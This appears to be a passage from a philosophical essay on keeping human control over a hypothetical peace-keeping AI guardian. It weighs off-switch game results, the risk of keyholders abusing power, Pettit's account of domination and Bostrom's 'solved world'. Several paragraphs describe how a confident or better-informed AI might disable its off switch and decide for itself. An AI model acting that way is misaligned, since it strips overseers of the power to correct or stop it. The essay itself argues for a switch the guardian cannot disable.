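At *e* = 0.1 this is 5, still much better than acting unchecked. At *e* = 0.4 it is 2, and oversight no longer helps, because the guardian would also have a 40% chance of being wrong if it went ahead. When the gain and the loss are equally large, an overseer is useful only if she makes fewer mistakes than the guardian would.

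Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. In their more general formula, a robot has more reason to defer to a person when it is less sure of its goal and when her choices follow her real interests more closely. The more strongly it expects its plan to turn out well, the more it loses each time she wrongly overrules it.

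Later work kept the same trade-off, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes as a fine balance. A robot that is too sure of itself has little reason to defer to a person it considers irrational, while one that is too unsure is useless because it asks permission for everything. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends signals about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate those preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is still uncertain, so a robot whose model ignores its own uncertainty may disable the switch.

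A guardian may not defer to people for a million years, because it would keep learning what they want. Once it was 99% sure that a dam was a good idea, deferring to an overseer who erred 2% of the time would make a mistake more likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn what the person wants only from her choice about whether to switch it off. A guardian with other sources of information might disable its off switch, study people in some other way, and then decide for itself.

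Oversight is more valuable if the guardian is overconfident or if some mistakes are far worse than others. If the guardian believes it is 99% likely to be right about the dam when the true figure is 60%, it will dismiss an overseer who errs 10% of the time and lower the expected value from 5 to 2. If a plan has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500, even an overseer who is wrong a third of the time is better than letting the guardian act alone, because wrongly blocking a good plan does much less harm than allowing a bad one. So the council has good reason to keep a switch that the guardian can't disable, and to use it only for decisions that could do enormous and permanent harm.

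### What the calculations leave out

The rule for guarding compares staying for ever with leaving for ever, but the councillors could also stay for a while and then decide. Suppose the unguarded peace is equally likely to face a danger of 0.01% or 1% per year. Leaving now is worth 5,050 good years on average, and keeping the guardian permanently, with *m* at 0.05%, is worth 1,500. If another century of study would reveal which danger is real, the council could stay for that century, then leave if the danger is 0.01% and keep the guardian if it is 1%. This plan is worth about 5,500 good years on average. Arrow and Fisher's point about the valley therefore applies to standing down, since a council that dissolves for good can't come back if it was wrong to leave.

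But a councillor could give the same reason for staying in every later century. Like the machine with the missiles, she could always say that a little more checking would help. The council could guard against this by deciding beforehand what it hopes to learn and what result would make it step down. It might also let someone else judge the result, because councillors who enjoy their work will be tempted to find it inconclusive.

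Staying can become irreversible too. If somebody has a 0.05% chance each year of seizing the council's powers, there is about a 39% chance that somebody will do so within 1,000 years. The rule treats every end of the peace as equally bad, but a tyrant with the power to overrule every city could be much worse than an ordinary war. Say each seizure leads to 1,000 years that are as bad as the peaceful years were good. The value of keeping the guardian then falls from 1,500 good years to about 670, which is less than the 1,000 that leaving is worth. (If a collapse without a guardian also tended to end in tyranny, leaving would look worse as well.)

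People can also abuse a power without seizing anything. Whoever can switch off the guardian can threaten to do it and demand favours from cities that depend on its protection. The switch lets the council turn off the guardian, but it may let the council's enemies do so too.

Dividing the power would reduce this danger. Suppose five people hold keys to the switch and any three can use it. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is less than 1%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The true risk would be higher, because someone rich enough to bribe one keyholder could probably bribe three. Three honest people would also have to agree before the switch could do any good, and they might take too long.

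### Whether a kind guardian can wrong people

The reasons given so far for keeping control concern only what it prevents or makes possible. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to care about it for its own sake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is free only if nobody dominates her, meaning that nobody can interfere in her choices as they please. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if his master is gentle and never gives him an order. *Just Freedom* (2014) uses the example of Nora from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but the law gives him the power to forbid it, so her freedom to act depends on his goodwill.

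A guardian that nobody oversees would put everyone in the position of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even if it never interfered with an innocent choice in a million years, its subjects would still have to hope that it stayed kind. On Pettit's view, that would be enough to wrong them. Improving the guardian's character would not help, because people object to a master having power over them, however well he uses it.

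An obvious objection to removing the guardian is that people may end up with worse masters. The strongest cities could dominate the weakest, and a general could rule citizens more harshly than the machine did. Pettit would accept much of this. He thinks people need a state to protect them from one another, and that it doesn't dominate them if they share control of it and can effectively contest its decisions. His view therefore supports a guardian that answers to the public much more than it supports having no guardian. It also counts against the council, which can overrule any city but can't be dismissed by anyone in the cities.

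Another reply is that some machines can't dominate anyone because, on Pettit's account, only agents can. A mountain range restricts where people can go, but it doesn't dominate them. A simple device that could only jam one type of weapon might be more like the mountains than like Torvald. But a device that had to decide what counted as a weapon would be exercising judgement over people, and a guardian of peace could hardly avoid making such decisions.

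If public control made war much more likely, people would have to choose between domination and danger. Pettit treats freedom from domination as something to promote, so he can allow a little more domination in one place to prevent much more in another. The rule for guarding would count domination as part of the yearly cost *c*. Someone who thought that living under an unaccountable guardian took away 40% of life's value would accept one only if it cut the total danger by more than 40%, and someone who thought it took away nearly all of life's value would almost never accept one. The objection justifies some extra risk for the sake of accountability, but it seems hard to believe that people would be better off dead in a war than safe under a guardian they couldn't vote out.

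### Having nothing left to secure

Control might also matter to the people who exercise it. If the peace needs no guarding, the councillors lose the work that gave their lives purpose, and everybody else may lose theirs too. Bostrom explores this worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology can do anything that needs doing. Paid work disappears first, and then much of what people do in their spare time loses its point. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, and parents may wonder whether a machine would raise their children better. A person in such a world could be healthy, rich and cheerful, and still have nothing to do that anyone needs her to do.

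One might conclude that people should keep guarding their civilisation themselves, even if a machine or a lasting balance of forces could do it just as well, because the work is important and gives them a purpose.

However, the work is important only if the danger is real. Doctors found great purpose in fighting smallpox, but it would have been monstrous to leave some of it in circulation so that their successors could find the same purpose. If the peace would last without the guards, their work is unnecessary, and they will probably realize it. If the council turns down a permanent safeguard to keep them useful, it is risking other people's lives so that the guards can find their work satisfying.

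Bostrom also suggests that people in a solved world could create purposes for themselves. A golfer accepts pointless rules about how to get a ball into a hole, and then cares about doing it. Promises, friendships and traditions could also give people purposes that depend on who carries them out. If a dying man asks his daughter to sing at his funeral, neither a recording nor a machine with a better voice is a substitute.

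Some people want to be needed for something serious, and leisure won't satisfy someone who used to prevent wars. But very few people in any civilisation have had a job like that. Farmers and schoolteachers living under the council never guarded the peace, and presumably didn't find life empty for that reason. If machines took over farming and teaching as well, those people would lose something too, but keeping a council in power wouldn't give it back.
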